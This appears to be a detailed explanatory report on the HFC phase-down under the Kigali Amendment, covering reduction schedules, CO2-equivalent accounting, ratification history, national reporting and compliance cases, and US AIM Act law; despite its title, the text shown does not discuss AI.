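# The HFC Phase-Down After the Kigali Amendment: Commitments, Measured Results and Lessons for Monitoring AI Rules

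## What HFCs are and what the Kigali Amendment requires

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are synthetic gases made of hydrogen, fluorine and carbon. They are used mainly as refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of a refrigerator or an air-conditioned room. They do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add 18 HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under this Kigali Amendment, countries must cut production and consumption of the gases by 80 to 85% over the following three decades.

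Besides using HFCs for cooling, manufacturers use them to blow insulating foam, propel medicine out of inhalers and fill fire extinguishers. Cooling equipment and heat pumps accounted for 91% of global HFC emissions in 2020 and foams for 5.5%, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Those shares come from a model in which HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making an older refrigerant called HCFC-22, makes up only 0.03% of the total. Liang, Rigby and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, worked from measurements of the air and estimated that HFC-23 accounted for about 20% of the warming effect of HFC emissions that year.

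HFCs spread because of the ozone treaty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the earlier refrigerants, carry chlorine up to the ozone layer, where it destroys ozone. As the treaty phased out CFCs, industry moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and then to HFCs, which contain no chlorine or bromine. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the final version of the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing, *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty already had a working system of limits on production and trade. The Secretariat argues that this system suited gases with known substitutes better than the emission controls of the UN climate agreements did.

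### Counting in CO2-equivalent

A tonne of one HFC can cause far more warming than a tonne of another, so the limits apply to tonnes weighted by global warming potential (GWP). A gas's GWP is the warming that a tonne of it causes over 100 years, relative to the warming from a tonne of CO2. Multiplying a gas's tonnage by its GWP gives its CO2-equivalent. The treaty text, reprinted in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), assigns each listed gas a GWP, from 53 for HFC-152 to 14,800 for HFC-23.

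Take R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant. By weight it is half HFC-32, with a GWP of 675, and half HFC-125, with a GWP of 3,500. One tonne therefore counts as

(0.5 × 675) + (0.5 × 3,500) = 2,087.5 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

HFC-125 supplies 84% of that total. A manufacturer that fills its new air conditioners with pure HFC-32 cuts the count per tonne by 68%, from 2,087.5 to 675, without using less gas. Many are doing this. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), by one of the treaty's expert panels, describes how HFC-32 and other gases with lower GWPs are taking market share from R-410A. Since the limits cover all the listed HFCs together, each country can choose which ones to give up. It can meet an early target by changing the mix, and its tonnage may rise while its CO2-equivalent falls.

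The GWPs in the treaty stay fixed until the parties (the countries that have joined it) agree to adjust them. Scientists have since revised some of the values. HFC-143a, for example, has a GWP of 4,470 in the treaty but 5,080 in *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded*, a plain-language guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Fixed values keep a country's target from shifting with each new estimate, but totals in scientific papers may therefore differ from totals in treaty data, even for the same amount of gas.

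Only gases on the treaty's list count towards the limits. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of refrigerants, are not listed. The best known of them, HFO-1234yf, breaks down in about 12 days and has a GWP below 1, so leaving it out has little effect on the climate. The effect of leaving out other gases is harder to judge. Liang and colleagues mention about 110 unlisted HFCs with GWPs at least as high as that of HFC-152, and report that no information exists on how much of them is produced or is in the air. Blends can also be undercounted. TEAP lists R-496A, a new refrigerant for very low temperatures, with a GWP of 12,474, but under the treaty it counts as only 5,594 because only one of its three ingredients, HFC-23, is on the list.

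### What "consumption" means

In ordinary speech, to consume a refrigerant would mean to use it up. The treaty's term is a piece of bookkeeping, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, the current text of the Protocol's definitions, sets out in two steps:

- production = the amount made − the amount destroyed by approved methods − the amount used up as raw material for other chemicals
- consumption = production + imports − exports

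Suppose a country's factories make 100 tonnes of an HFC and turn 30 of them into other chemicals. The country's production counts as 70 tonnes. If it also imports 20 tonnes and exports 40, its consumption counts as 50 tonnes, whether the HFC has gone into new air conditioners or is sitting in cylinders in a warehouse.

HFCs inside a finished product do not count as controlled substances. When a factory fills an air conditioner with refrigerant and ships it abroad, the refrigerant still counts toward the exporting country's consumption, although it will probably leak in the importing country.

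The subtraction for raw material has a large effect on HCFC-22. Countries are phasing it out as a refrigerant, but the treaty sets no limit on making it as an ingredient in other products, mainly fluoropolymers such as Teflon. Countries reported 990,395 tonnes for raw-material use in 2024, slightly more than the year before, according to TEAP. Making this HCFC-22 can generate HFC-23.

### The reduction schedules

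Each country's cuts are measured from a baseline in CO2-equivalent. The baseline is the country's average HFC consumption over three years plus an allowance for the HCFCs it was still entitled to use. Developed countries use their average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of their HCFC baseline. Developing countries have later reference years and a larger allowance. Countries that make HFCs also have a limit on production, which falls by the same percentages.

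| | Developed countries | Developing countries, Group 1 | Developing countries, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at baseline | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Further cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final level | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Each percentage is a cut from the baseline and applies until the next step. A freeze means a country may not exceed its baseline from that year on. At the end of 2026, developed countries may consume up to 60% of their baselines and Group 1 countries up to 100% of theirs. Group 2 countries have no limit yet, and 2026 is the last year used to calculate their baselines.

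Article 5 parties are developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person when the Protocol took effect for them. They are named after the article that gives them later deadlines. Most, including China, are in Group 1. Group 2 consists of ten countries with very hot climates, where some substitutes work less well. *Kigali Amendment*, a summary on a fluorocarbon industry website, lists them as Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Five countries on the developed side (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) have a more generous baseline and smaller first cuts, of 5% in 2020 and 35% in 2025. From 2029 they follow the same schedule as other developed countries.

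The steps are uneven. The consumption limit for Group 2 countries falls from 70% of their baselines in 2046 to 15% in 2047, which is most of their total cut. No group has to cut consumption to zero, which is why the process is called a phase-down rather than a phase-out. The parties can also exempt particular uses, and countries with very high temperatures may qualify for a separate exemption.

### Limits on supply, and emissions from old equipment

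Everything in the table concerns how much gas countries make and buy, but the effect on the climate depends on how much escapes. Liang and colleagues put the delay between manufacture and emission at months to decades, depending on the use. A spray can empties quickly, while an air conditioner may leak a little each year and lose the rest when it is scrapped. Foam in a wall can hold its gas even longer.

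A country's emissions can continue for years after its consumption stops. Suppose a country buys 100 tonnes of refrigerant every year and puts it into machines that run for 15 years without leaking, then release all of it when scrapped. After 15 years, the country holds 1,500 tonnes in working machines and emits 100 tonnes a year. If it then stops buying refrigerant, its consumption drops to zero at once, and its report under the treaty would show complete success. But its emissions stay at 100 tonnes a year for another 15 years unless someone recovers the gas from the old machines first.

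Specialists call the gas in existing equipment and foam the bank. *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks* (2026), by the campaign group EIA (Environmental Investigation Agency), estimates that the world's banks of HFCs and ozone-depleting gases together hold 13 to 24 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent and emit about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the gas already in place would last about nine to sixteen years. EIA warns that the figures are only indicative, and TEAP also finds large gaps in the data, especially for developing countries. The Kigali Amendment does not require anyone to recover this gas, so any such duty comes from national or regional law.

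So a fall in reported consumption is good evidence about future emissions but weak evidence about present ones. According to NOAA's guide, even with full compliance, annual HFC emissions would keep rising for years after the first cuts and peak some time before 2040. The delay is due partly to developing countries' later deadlines and partly to the bank of HFCs already in equipment and products.

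Controlling supply still made practical sense, because a government can measure the gas that leaves chemical plants or passes through ports but cannot meter every refrigerator. Gas that is never made cannot leak, so limiting supply eventually limits emissions, provided that the limit covers the gas in question and people report honestly.

A limit on supply does little to control HFC-23, which has few buyers and is mostly produced as a by-product, whether or not anyone wants it. HFC-23 is the only gas whose emissions the amendment regulates directly. Since 2020, factories that make HCFCs or HFCs have had to destroy their by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", and governments must report each plant's emissions. This duty to destroy the gas is a control measure, although it sets no maximum number of tonnes, so NOAA's guide goes too far in describing the amendment as having "no specific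 control measures" for HFC-23 emissions. One tonne of HFC-23 counts for as much as seven tonnes of R-410A, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for 228 years on average, compared with 14 for HFC-134a, another widely used refrigerant.

### The treaty's institutions

The Protocol's member countries make decisions at a yearly Meeting of the Parties. The Ozone Secretariat, a UN office in Nairobi, prepares those meetings and collects the annual data report each country must submit under Article 7. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) reviews the ozone layer and the atmosphere at least every four years. It also compares emissions calculated from atmospheric measurements with emissions added up from reports, as its terms of reference in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) require. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises on substitutes, costs and ways of destroying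 the gases, and relies heavily on the data countries send to the Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance, pays the agreed extra costs developing countries incur in meeting their obligations.

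## How countries joined and when the amendment took effect

Delegates adopted the Kigali Amendment early on 15 October 2016, after an all-night sitting that ended seven years of negotiation, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, explains how the Protocol's limits can change. Members can tighten limits on gases already on the Protocol's list through an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically, but adding new gases requires an amendment, which governments must ratify. Since HFCs were new to the treaty, adoption alone did not bind any country, and each government had to decide separately whether to accept the limits.

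### From adoption to entry into force

The amendment was to take effect on 1 January 2019 if at least 20 parties had joined by then, and otherwise 90 days after the twentieth joined. Parties can join by ratification, acceptance or approval, which have the same legal effect. Mali was the first to join, on 31 March 2017. Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago raised the total from 19 to 21 on 17 November 2017. Three days later, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017) gave notice that the amendment would take effect on 1 January 2019.

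The amendment's restrictions on HFC trade with countries outside it do not start until 1 January 2033. They needed 70 ratifications, and Chad's, on 26 March 2019, was the seventieth. Until 2033, a country outside the amendment can keep buying HFCs from members, so it risks little by waiting to join.

Countries that joined before 2019 were bound from 1 January 2019. Any country that joins later is bound from the ninetieth day after it deposits its ratification document with the UN. Nigeria ratified on 20 December 2018 and was bound 12 days later, while Poland ratified on 7 January 2019 and was bound from 7 April. More recently, Madagascar ratified on 10 August 2026 and was bound from 8 November, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's notice *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change as 174th country to ratify* (2026).

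The largest economies joined between 2018 and 2022. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) gives joining dates of 27 September 2018 for the European Union, 17 June 2021 for China, 27 September 2021 for India and 31 October 2022 for the United States, a few weeks after the Senate voted in favour. Of these, only the EU was bound when the amendment first took effect. Under the 90-day rule, China was bound from 15 September 2021, India from 26 December 2021 and the United States from 29 January 2023.

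### The pace of ratification

| Date | Parties to the amendment | Share of the Protocol's present 198 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2018 | 58 | 29% |
| 1 January 2019 | 65 | 33% |
| 3 November 2022 | 143 | 72% |
| 27 October 2023 | 155 | 78% |
| 1 November 2024 | 160 | 81% |
| 7 November 2025 | 169 | 85% |
| October 2026 | 175 | 88% |
| 18 November 2026 | 176 | 89% |

The first figure comes from the trade news site Cooling Post's *Kigali ratifiers climbs to 58* (2018) and matches the official record in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019). The Cooling Post article dates the Comoros's ratification two months too early, but this does not affect the total. The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 are the parties' own yearly counts, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023), *Decision XXXVI/21* (2024) and *Decision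 XXXVII/17* (2025). The latest figure comes from allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), which republishes a report from the Kigali newspaper The New Times.

The pace of joining slowed after 2018. By the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's list, 42 parties joined that year, 26 in 2019, 21 in 2020 and 17 in each of the next two years. Eight or nine joined each year from 2023 to 2025, and four have joined so far in 2026. In 2024 the Secretariat called for every country to join by the amendment's tenth anniversary. When it made that call, 38 countries had not joined, and 16 of them had done so by November 2026.

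The table counts countries, so Palau has the same weight as China. The amendment has spread further when measured by population. The 175 parties in October 2026 had over 92% of the world's people.

Earlier amendments to the Protocol give some idea of whether this is fast. Each of them also needed 20 ratifications to start.

| Amendment | Adopted | Planned start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | June 1990 | 1 January 1992 | 10 August 1992 |
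| Copenhagen | November 1992 | 1 January 1994 | 14 June 1994 |
| Montreal | September 1997 | 1 January 1999 | 10 November 1999 |
| Beijing | December 1999 | 1 January 2001 | 25 February 2002 |
| Kigali | October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2019 |

All four earlier amendments took effect late because too few countries had ratified them in time. The Kigali Amendment reached the required 20 ratifications 13 months after adoption. Copenhagen, the fastest of the earlier four, took almost 16 months, and Beijing took nearly two years. The Protocol had far fewer members in the early 1990s, which made 20 ratifications harder to reach, but that explains little of the Beijing Amendment's delay.

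It is less clear whether 89% after ten years is fast. Each of the four earlier amendments had 197 parties by November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). But even the newest had been open for almost 26 years by then, so this precedent suggests that nearly all countries eventually join, but doesn't show how many to expect by year ten.

### Why countries joined when they did

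Some of the delay comes from ordinary domestic procedure. The EU and each of its member states had to join separately, although a single EU regulation already limited HFC supply in all of them. Finland and Germany joined in November 2017, Italy in May 2022 and Malta at the end of 2025. Spain applied the amendment provisionally from January 2022 and completed its acceptance in June 2023. These countries finished up to eight years apart under much the same HFC rules, so a late date is weak evidence that a government objects to the cuts.

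The treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office requires each party to license its imports and exports of HFCs, normally within three months of being bound. To do this, a country needs a law that covers HFCs, an office to issue licences and customs officers who can check them. Many existing members still find this hard. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), an agenda note for the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties, records that in July African countries proposed a checklist of features of an effective licensing system and a study of free software that customs offices could use. A group of richer countries made a similar proposal. The November meeting ended without agreement on either.

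Deadlines seem to have a good deal of influence on when countries join, at least among the hottest ones. Of the ten countries in Group 2, whose limits start only in 2028, only India joined before 2024. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman followed in 2024, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in the autumn of 2025. Iran, Iraq and Qatar have still not joined. Most of the group therefore put off joining until after the start of 2024–2026, the years that set their baselines.

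Late deadlines do not fully explain when countries joined. The first four (Mali, Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Rwanda) are developing countries in Group 1, and they joined more than six years before their freeze. A distant deadline lets countries wait, but it also makes joining early easier, since a new party has years to prepare before it must cut anything.

Developing countries that join can also receive funding. By October 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total. At their November meeting the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, to cover both HFCs and the remaining HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Ratification dates alone cannot show how much the prospect of funding speeds up ratification, because countries that joined in 2017 had that prospect as well as those that waited until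 2025.

### The 22 parties still outside

In mid-November 2026, allAfrica listed the following parties to the Protocol as outside the amendment:

- Africa: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan
- Asia and the Middle East: Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Myanmar, Qatar, the State of Palestine, Timor-Leste and Yemen
- The Caribbean and South America: Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica and Suriname
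- Europe and Central Asia: Kazakhstan, Monaco, Ukraine and Uzbekistan

The Secretariat's notes on ratification record dates and totals but no reasons. Several of these countries are at war or have unsettled governments, which may plausibly explain why they have not joined, but this hardly applies to Monaco or Jamaica. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, two of the five countries with a milder schedule, would start at that schedule's 35% cut if they joined now.

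The State of Palestine has asked the other parties to classify it as an Article 5 party, which would give it later deadlines and allow it to seek support from the Multilateral Fund. Informal talks in July 2025 covered its ratification of the Protocol's amendments and the data it would need to submit. Many parties backed the request, but the parties as a whole did not reach consensus. In November 2025, when the State of Palestine asked to postpone the matter for a year, the United States and Israel repeated their general reservations about it.

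The remaining countries may not ratify soon. When TEAP estimated how much money the Multilateral Fund would need, it assumed that all 19 Article 5 parties that had not yet ratified would do so. Japan questioned this assumption in July 2026, and TEAP conceded that it was optimistic, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Governments then asked TEAP to recalculate using realistic ratification rates.

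### What late ratification changes

Countries that join late must meet the same deadlines as the rest of their group. The IIR's *Looking back on 2025*, a review of that year's new members, notes that some joined after their freeze date had passed and that their schedules stayed the same. At least ten Group 1 countries have joined since the group's freeze began in January 2024: Guatemala, Thailand, Djibouti and Papua New Guinea in 2024, Nepal, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Brunei, the Central African Republic and Mauritania in 2025, and Madagascar in 2026. The freeze did not apply to what they consumed before they were bound, but once bound they have the same limit as everyone else in the group. Madagascar has barely two years to prepare for the 10% cut in 2029.

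A Group 1 country's baseline is based on its HFC consumption in 2020–2022 whenever it joins, so waiting does not increase it. A country whose consumption has grown since then may have to cut sharply as soon as it becomes a party. The exemption for very hot countries could ease the cuts for the Central African Republic and Mauritania in some types of air conditioner, but the IIR found that no country had made full use of the exemption by the end of 2025.

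Azerbaijan joined late, and the parties have not yet decided which schedule it will follow. It ratified at the end of 2025 and then asked the other parties to apply paragraphs 2 and 4 of the treaty's HFC article, which contain the milder schedule that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have. The IIR lists Azerbaijan as a developing country with a 2024 freeze, but these paragraphs do not apply to developing countries. On the ordinary schedule for developed countries, Azerbaijan's first limit as a party is 60% of its baseline. The milder schedule would allow it 65% until 2029. In July 2026 other governments asked for more information and postponed the decision to the November meeting.

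Late ratification also leaves gaps in the data. A party's duty to report HFCs under Article 7 starts only when the amendment binds it, so the Secretariat may have no figures for earlier years, or only figures reconstructed later by the country. According to the IIR, a country that lacks HFC data for its baseline years may estimate its consumption from its HCFC baseline, and Saudi Arabia has used this method. If such an estimate went into a country's baseline, any error in it would carry over into every later limit.

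Coverage of HFC-23 has large gaps because the duty to destroy the gas and report emissions applies only to countries already bound by the amendment. China, which makes most of the world's HCFC-22 and therefore much of its HFC-23, did not have to report under the amendment until it was bound in September 2021. India's duty began that December and the United States' in January 2023.

The Article 7 totals for HFC-23 are therefore incomplete for 2019 to 2022. They leave out plants in countries that had not yet joined, unless those governments volunteered figures, and a missing report does not mean zero emissions. Atmospheric measurements include HFC-23 from every country, so part of any difference between the reported and measured totals for those years may reflect who had joined. From 2023 onwards, China, India, the United States and the EU were all bound to report, so non-membership can account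 for much less of any difference.

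## What countries report and whether they have met their limits

Each country reports its production, imports and exports every year under Article 7, and the Ozone Secretariat uses the report to check whether the country has kept to its HFC limit. If it has not, the case may go to the Implementation Committee, ten governments elected by the parties to deal with breaches of the Protocol. The Committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026), a Secretariat official told members in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, the Committee had never done so.

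The verdict therefore depends mostly on what governments say about themselves. Officials do run checks, but these mainly compare one document with another.

### From an import licence to a national total

In a small importing country such as Belize, a company needs a licence to bring in refrigerant, and each shipment comes with an invoice and a packing list. The national ozone unit, the government office that handles treaty work, enters the amounts in a master sheet and adds them up. A country with chemical plants also needs production figures from the companies that run them.

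Countries can misreport their HFC consumption by mistake. Belize reported 1,137,903 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2021, more than nine times its figure for 2022. Its ozone unit had made a conversion error, and the correct figure was 112,035 tonnes. Because 2021 was one of the years used to set Belize's baseline, the error roughly tripled its limit, making it unlikely that Belize would ever appear on a list of possible breaches. Belize found the problem itself and asked the other parties to cut its baseline by 67%. Few governments have much reason to make such a request. The Secretariat repeated the calculation and got the same result, and the Committee supported the request.

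Some countries have trouble collecting the import data they need to report. Mali's licensing system was not fully working in its baseline years. In Somalia, the intelligence agency keeps records of imported chemicals, and the officials who report under the treaty have struggled to get copies. Armenia has acknowledged trouble monitoring online purchases.

By July 2026, 167 of the amendment's 173 parties had notified the Secretariat that they had a licensing system for HFCs. A notification shows that a system exists, but not how well customs officers run it. Tightening the rules on licensing and reporting is politically difficult. At the November 2025 Meeting of the Parties (MOP 37), several delegates objected to heavier reporting duties and to linking licensing systems to compliance, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

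### What the Secretariat checks

Governments must send each year's figures by 30 September of the following year. For 2024, 170 of the Protocol's 198 parties met the deadline and 194 had reported a month later, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). By July 2026 only Armenia had not reported. Armenia was also asking for a baseline 56% higher than its existing one, a request the Committee had found poorly documented at four meetings in a row.

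The Secretariat converts the tonnages to CO2-equivalent and compares each country's total with its limit. It also asks countries about gaps in their reports. Eight parties left cells blank in their forms for 2024, and all confirmed that they had meant zero.

Blends cause more trouble, because countries may report them whole, as separate ingredients, or as some of each. If an official enters a tonne of R-410A both as a blend and as its two ingredients, the country's reported consumption rises by 4,175 tonnes of CO2-equivalent instead of 2,087.5.

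Zambia made this kind of mistake when it reported 1,166,837 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2024, against a limit of 699,513. In October 2025 it blamed a typing error, but its new figures were still over the limit, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). In March 2026 it explained that it had counted some blends and their ingredients twice. It submitted a third set of figures, which it said it had checked against its revenue authority's records. These were below the limit, and the Committee closed the case.

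Trade data offer a better check, since one country's reported exports should match another's reported imports. Exporters named the destination for 99% of the exports they reported for 2024, but importers named the source for only 72% of imports. The Secretariat sent the export figures to the 161 destination countries. It also offered the import figures to the 71 countries that importers had named as sources, and 25 accepted. Governments are largely left to follow up mismatches themselves. They can also consult each other before a shipment leaves, through a voluntary online system called iPIC. According to UNEP OzonAction, the UN office that helps developing countries comply, 112 countries and the EU use iPIC.

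The Multilateral Fund provides another check on developing countries. Countries that receive its money send it a separate yearly report, broken down by use, and the Fund's staff compare this with the Article 7 report. Countries may enter blends differently in the two reports, which makes them hard to compare. The Fund also has some countries' consumption verified before it releases more money, which is the closest thing to an audit in the reporting process. Armenia's next verification will cover the disputed baseline years, with results due in 2027.

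### How one breach became a plan of action

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean island state, reported in February 2025 that its HFC consumption in 2024 was 45,975 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, above its limit of 25,280. If all of it had been R-410A, the country would have consumed about 22 tonnes of the refrigerant, compared with the 12 its limit allowed.

The Secretariat wrote to the government on 25 July, and the government had three months to answer. It replied that demand had jumped as the country recovered from the pandemic and from a volcanic eruption in 2021, and it later pointed to new hotels and a new port. It offered a plan to bring consumption back under the limit in 2034, so that owners could recover what they had spent on existing equipment. Many Committee members thought this far too slow, and one suggested 2029. In November MOP 37 declared the country in non-compliance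 and asked for a revised plan.

By then the government had already restricted imports in January 2025, and consumption that year fell to 17,599 tonnes, 30% below the limit. But the restrictions made it hard to meet demand for gas to service existing equipment, so in January 2026 the government raised the import quota again. That June it submitted a revised plan that allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, 42% above the limit, and promised to return to the limit in 2027. In July the Committee welcomed the plan and sent a draft decision to the next Meeting of the Parties, MOP 38.

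Under the draft, Saint Vincent must strengthen its licensing and quota rules by 2027, train technicians, and ban or gradually reduce imports of equipment that uses high-GWP HFCs. As long as it works towards its targets, the other parties will treat it as a member in good standing, and it will keep its access to aid. The Multilateral Fund has approved a total of $2.1 million to help the country comply with the Protocol.

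If the plan fails, the parties may consider cutting off the country's HFC supply. They have imposed a penalty of this kind only once, when MOP 37 suspended HCFC trade with North Korea, which had repeatedly missed its HCFC targets. The suspension probably had little effect on North Korea's supply, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs there after 2021.

### How many countries met their limits

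Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's October 2026 briefing. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and the totals for developing countries began to fall in 2023. The briefing's executive summary gives no tonnages for these changes, so it doesn't show how large they were.

If developing countries' consumption was already lower in 2023 than in 2022, the world total could have risen in 2023 only if developed countries reported more. The United States' duty to report began only in 2023, which could explain some of that increase without any rise in actual consumption.

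EIA (2025) gave a less favourable count in a December briefing for the Multilateral Fund's executive committee. Of 122 countries with enough data, 14 consumed more HFCs than their baselines in the latest year available. Eleven of these were at least 25% above their baselines, and two consumed more than double. But not all 14 had broken a rule. Some of the data were for 2023, before the freeze for Group 1 countries began, and the parties had postponed judgment on one of the 14, Saint Lucia, because the pandemic had distorted its baseline.

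MOP 37 found four countries in breach of their HFC limits: Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia. The Committee added a possible fifth, Cabo Verde, in July 2026. The table gives the figures each country first reported for 2024, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| Country | Limit | Reported consumption | Excess | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 343% | Seeking a higher baseline |
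| Cabo Verde | 38,791 | 108,546 | 180% | Had not answered the Secretariat |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 25,280 | 45,975 | 82% | Revised plan submitted |
| Zambia | 699,513 | 1,166,837 | 67% | Cleared after correcting its data |
| Tajikistan | 424,270 | 456,901 | 8% | No plan submitted |

Without Zambia, the combined excess is about 1.5 million tonnes, over 90% of it from Mali. Breaches this small make little difference to the world total. For comparison, South Africa's baseline is 13.8 million tonnes.

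Mali's case may be hard to settle. It wants its baseline raised by 273.5%, to about 1.49 million tonnes, which is still less than the consumption it reported for 2024. By July it had supplied only signed declarations from importers, and the Committee asked for more documents. Tajikistan's excess is small, but its limit fell sharply in 2025. To comply that year, it would have had to cut consumption by more than a third from its 2024 level.

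Governments clear many suspected breaches by revising their figures. In late 2025 the Secretariat had a list of 16 parties with possible breaches involving HFCs or older gases. By July 2026, Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia had cleared themselves by correcting their data, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco had done so by having their baselines revised. Such corrections may well be right, as Belize's was. But the Secretariat questions a country when its consumption looks too high for its limit, so an error that makes consumption look too low, or a baseline too high, is more likely to go uncorrected.

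### Compliance without a cut

A country can also comply while using far more HFCs than before. Botswana's consumption in 2024 was 152% above its 2020–2022 average, but it stayed within its limit because the allowance for HCFCs makes up 60% of its baseline. EIA argues that this allowance is too generous in most developing countries. The allowance is based on countries still using 65% of their HCFC baselines in 2020–2022, but the average they reported was 41%. Negotiators intended to allow some growth, since countries would be replacing HCFCs with HFCs. But meeting such a limit is little evidence that a country has begun to cut its HFC use.

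EIA's figures also show some countries finishing very close to their limits. In 2024, Angola was 19 tonnes of CO2-equivalent below its limit of 3,878,000, and Eritrea was 13 tonnes below its limit of 169,249. Nineteen tonnes of CO2-equivalent is about nine kilograms of R-410A, roughly one cylinder. This may have an innocent explanation, because consumption will match the limit if a government sets import quotas that add up to exactly that amount and importers use them in full. But the national total would look the same if officials had reported the amounts on the licences instead of the amounts that arrived.

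### Gas the reports miss

If a factory makes HFCs without reporting them and sells them domestically, the gas is missing from both the production and consumption figures, so the country's figures remain consistent. Smuggled gas is also missing from the importing country's reported consumption. Comparing the two countries' trade reports may reveal it if the exporter declared the shipment, but not if both the exporter and the importer hid it.

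HCFCs, which countries report through the same system, show how gas can go missing from the totals. EIA found that developing countries as a group reported more HCFC production than consumption in every year from 2014 to 2024. The total surplus equals 1.7 times their permitted consumption for 2025. EIA treats this surplus as a potential extra supply, although gas that stays in the country that made it already counts as consumption there. If the reports are accurate, the surplus must have gone to developed countries. Otherwise, some importing countries have failed to declare what they received.

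Legal stockpiling is harder to spot because it breaks no rule. Importers who expected the 2024 cut and freeze had good reason to buy extra gas in 2023 and use it later. That would raise reported consumption in 2023 and lower it in 2024, even if the amount going into equipment stayed the same. The reported peak and fall fit this pattern, though a real decline in use would also produce a fall. Figures for 2025 should help to distinguish stockpiling from a real decline, but only 113 parties had submitted theirs by mid-July 2026.

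Leaks from existing equipment show up in the consumption figures only when owners buy gas to replace what has escaped. Air sampling can detect a gas even if no one declared it, though often years after its purchase.

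## United States law before and after ratification in 2022

The United States began limiting HFCs on 1 January 2022, almost 13 months before the Kigali Amendment bound it. Congress had already passed a domestic law requiring the same percentage cuts, so the cuts did not depend on ratification. In 2026 the government relaxed some of the rules made under that law but did not change the limit on the country's total HFC supply.

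### A law that industry wanted

President Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act on 27 December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term, as part of a large spending bill that also contained pandemic relief. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed the new powers. It had tried to make manufacturers replace HFCs under an older law on ozone-depleting gases, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that that law did not allow this, because HFCs do not deplete ozone.

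The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby, backed both the Act and the Kigali Amendment, according to Daly (2026), in *Trump reverses grocery, air conditioning pollution regulations because they're too woke*. Environmental groups also supported the Act. Industry's motives were at least partly commercial. Two American companies, Chemours and Honeywell, had developed replacement refrigerants that they sell worldwide, and demand for these grows as the supply of the old gases shrinks. The two companies also benefited from the old gases, together receiving 42% of the country's consumption allowances in 2023, according to EPA's *HFC Data Hub*.

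The Act has three parts:

- EPA must cut the production and consumption of HFCs by issuing fewer allowances over time.
- EPA can regulate how people handle refrigerant already in use, including leaks, recovery and recycling.
- EPA can restrict HFCs in particular kinds of new equipment.

Congress set the timetable for the national limit in the Act. For new equipment, it said only that the agency "may by rule restrict" the use of HFCs. A later administration can therefore loosen the equipment rules without Congress, but not the national limit.

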